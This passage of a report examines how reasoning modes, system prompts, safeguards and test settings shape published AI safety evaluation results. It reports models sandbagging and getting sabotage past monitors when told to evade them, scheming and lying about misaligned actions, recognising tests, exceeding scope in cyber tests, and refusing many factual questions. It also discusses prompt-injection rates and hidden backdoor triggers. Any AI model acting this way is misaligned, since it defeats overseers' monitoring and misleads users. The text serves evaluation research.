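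| Prompt injection | Claude Mythos Preview | On | Acts as an agent |
| Attempts to defeat safety training | GPT-5.2 | Separate figures for Instant and Thinking | Chat prompts |
| Awareness of being tested | GPT-6 Astra | High effort | Run by Apollo Research |
| Scheming | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | On, with some extra runs off | Simulated agent tasks |
| Factual questions | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | On by default | No browsing or other tools |

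In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Single attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview result is labelled as the thinking variant, so the 0.1% applies only to thinking mode.

### What a combined score can hide

In its harmful-request tests, Anthropic combines the results from both settings if users can turn thinking on or off, and reports only the thinking-on results if thinking is always on. This fixed rule stops it from publishing only the better mode's results, but it also means that one model's score may cover both modes while another's covers only one.

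On the API (the interface for application developers), with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and Opus 5 to 96.34%. Fable 5.1's figure covers one mode, while Opus 5's should be an average of two. If both modes had equal weight, Opus 5's overall failure rate of 3.66% could reflect anything from 3.66% in each mode to 7.32% in one and zero in the other. A customer who always turns thinking off therefore can't tell from the average how often the model would fail in that mode.

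OpenAI reported separate results for the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2 on a test of attempts to defeat safety training. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the decline to grading errors and the rest to a real regression on some requests for illicit help. A combined score could have stayed level despite this decline. OpenAI lists Instant and Thinking as separate models, though, so a mode token may not be the only difference between them.

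### One set of weights in several products

Anthropic also tests its models with and without the system prompt it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site. It tested Fable 5.1 with thinking on in both cases.

| Fable 5.1 result | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |
| Appropriate conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |
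| Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |

The first two rows cover single requests in seven languages, and the last two cover longer conversations with a simulated user. Harmful answers to single requests were about 11 times as common without the system prompt as with it. The 60% is uncertain by 14 points either way, which is too little to explain the improvement to 94%.

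The system prompt also changes which model looks safer. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests on the API without a system prompt, but better on claude.ai, where Opus 5 scored 98.54%. Most of the API shortfall came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately graded such answers strictly.

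A system prompt is part of the setting in which a model runs, though it isn't a mode token. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, so even the claude.ai figures don't fully describe the finished product.

Safeguards can change a score too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

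Test results for the earlier Fable 5 depended on whether testers used Anthropic's own apps or the API. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the apps passed flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. Claude Code, one of those apps, recorded the switch in a log but not in the answer. On the API, the same prompts produced a refusal, and testers had to decide whether to count it as a failure or retry with Opus 4.8. A published score for "Fable 5" could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8.

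### Deception and awareness of being tested

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. That figure doesn't show how often this happens at low effort. A lower rate at low effort would be hard to interpret, because shorter reasoning leaves less text in which signs of awareness could appear.

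Written reasoning also doesn't reveal all of this awareness. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness that the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

Reasoning settings also affect how well a monitor can catch deception. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and therefore suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, presumably because the model would have to work out a harder plan in text that a monitor could read.

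If that is right, low-effort settings need their own monitoring tests, because they give a monitor less reasoning to read. The result comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Forkast also reports that monitors shown only the model's actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor doesn't have to rely entirely on written reasoning.

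Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its own reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering. OpenAI usually kept Claude's reasoning on and labelled the exceptions.

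The scheming test had 13 simulated agent tasks, each run 100 times. In one, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then had a strong reason to break the promise. OpenAI looked for misaligned actions and for lies about them afterwards. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, so OpenAI's choice to leave reasoning on made it look worse.

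Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scheming rates at each company, so the results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models more or less honest. OpenAI also warned that a few tasks could dominate the averages, and that it had developed almost all the tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models.

In another test, the models had to act as a mathematics tutor and help students without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. OpenAI called the result surprising, but the two differed in both model and mode, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

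Results on the tutor test also depended on a role marker, the developer message, which OpenAI's customers could use as a protection. The Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out for a fair comparison and put the instructions only in the system message. When OpenAI added the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75.

OpenAI tested factual questions with browsing and other tools turned off. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more errors. With browsing on, the test was almost trivial for current models. The tools-off results help researchers study how models handle uncertainty, but they are of little use for judging a product that can search the web.

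OpenAI didn't intend exact comparisons between the companies and cautioned against sweeping conclusions. But the exercise shows that testers can reach different rankings by changing the reasoning mode, the message role or the available tools.

### How outside evaluators choose settings

Outside evaluators often remove safeguards to learn what a model could do without them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked models to break into three connected simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the institute gave the models live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

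Such a test can reveal a danger that safeguards would otherwise hide, but customers can't use it to estimate how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. Everyone involved still has to understand the test's settings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes similar incidents during tests by Irregular, a security company. A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access.

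METR, a research group that tests how far AI can work on its own, examined Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic reports that METR's findings supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR later studied AI's effect on research inside Anthropic and estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. This estimate covers the whole company, whatever settings staff used, so it can't be broken down by mode.

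Some evaluators compare reasoning models with non-thinking versions. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) does this, but its non-thinking versions include both models with thinking turned off and separately trained chat models.

### How many trials full coverage would take

Suppose a model has three effort levels and three two-way settings: tools on or off, a system prompt present or absent, and a short or long conversation. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations.

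If a tester runs n independent trials of one combination and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound p on its failure rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 trials, p is about 1%. Testing all 24 combinations this way takes 24 × 300 = 7,200 trials. By the same formula, if a task in the scheming test had no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Even 7,200 trials don't give 95% confidence in all 24 bounds at once. If every combination failed 1% of the time, each would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the tester should expect about one of the 24 to show none by chance. Being 95% confident that every failure rate is below 1% takes about 615 trials per combination, or roughly 14,800 in total.

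Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. Adding a two-way setting like this would double the number of combinations to test, from 24 to 48, unless the developer could show that it changes only the speed.

#### Testing fewer combinations

A tester can save money by choosing combinations so that every pair of settings appears together at least once. Six are enough here:

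| Effort | Tools | System prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Off | Absent | Short |
| Low | On | Present | Long |
| Medium | Off | Absent | Long |
| Medium | On | Present | Short |
| High | Off | Present | Short |
| High | On | Absent | Long |

At 300 trials each, this takes 1,800 trials instead of 7,200. It should find a failure that depends on two particular settings, as with Ramjee's pair of triggers, if the failure is common enough and no other setting suppresses it.

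The plan can miss failures that occur only when three particular settings are combined, because it leaves out 20 of the 44 three-way combinations. One of these is high effort with both tools and a system prompt, which is an ordinary way to run an agent. A developer should add the most common and most dangerous missing combinations by hand.

A tester could also spread 300 trials at random over all 24 combinations. If none fails, the tester can put the average failure rate below about 1%. But if only one combination is unsafe, it could fail almost 24% of the time and still have a 5% chance of producing no failures in the test. Combining thinking and non-thinking results can hide failures in one mode in the same way, though to a lesser extent.

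#### Why the count can't cover an unknown trigger

These bounds apply only to prompts like those tested. Running one prompt 300 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but almost no information about others. More trials with plain questions wouldn't have revealed the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found with code-like formatting.

Unknown triggers are even harder to test for. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester who draws 7,200 prompts at random has about a 0.7% chance of seeing it. If the trigger never appears in the tester's pool of prompts, as with the password-locked models, the chance is zero. Trying every possible string is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens.

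Testers are more likely to find triggers if they search for cues, as Murray and colleagues did, but if the search finds nothing, they still don't know how often the model fails on triggers they missed. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment limited to particular contexts is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.
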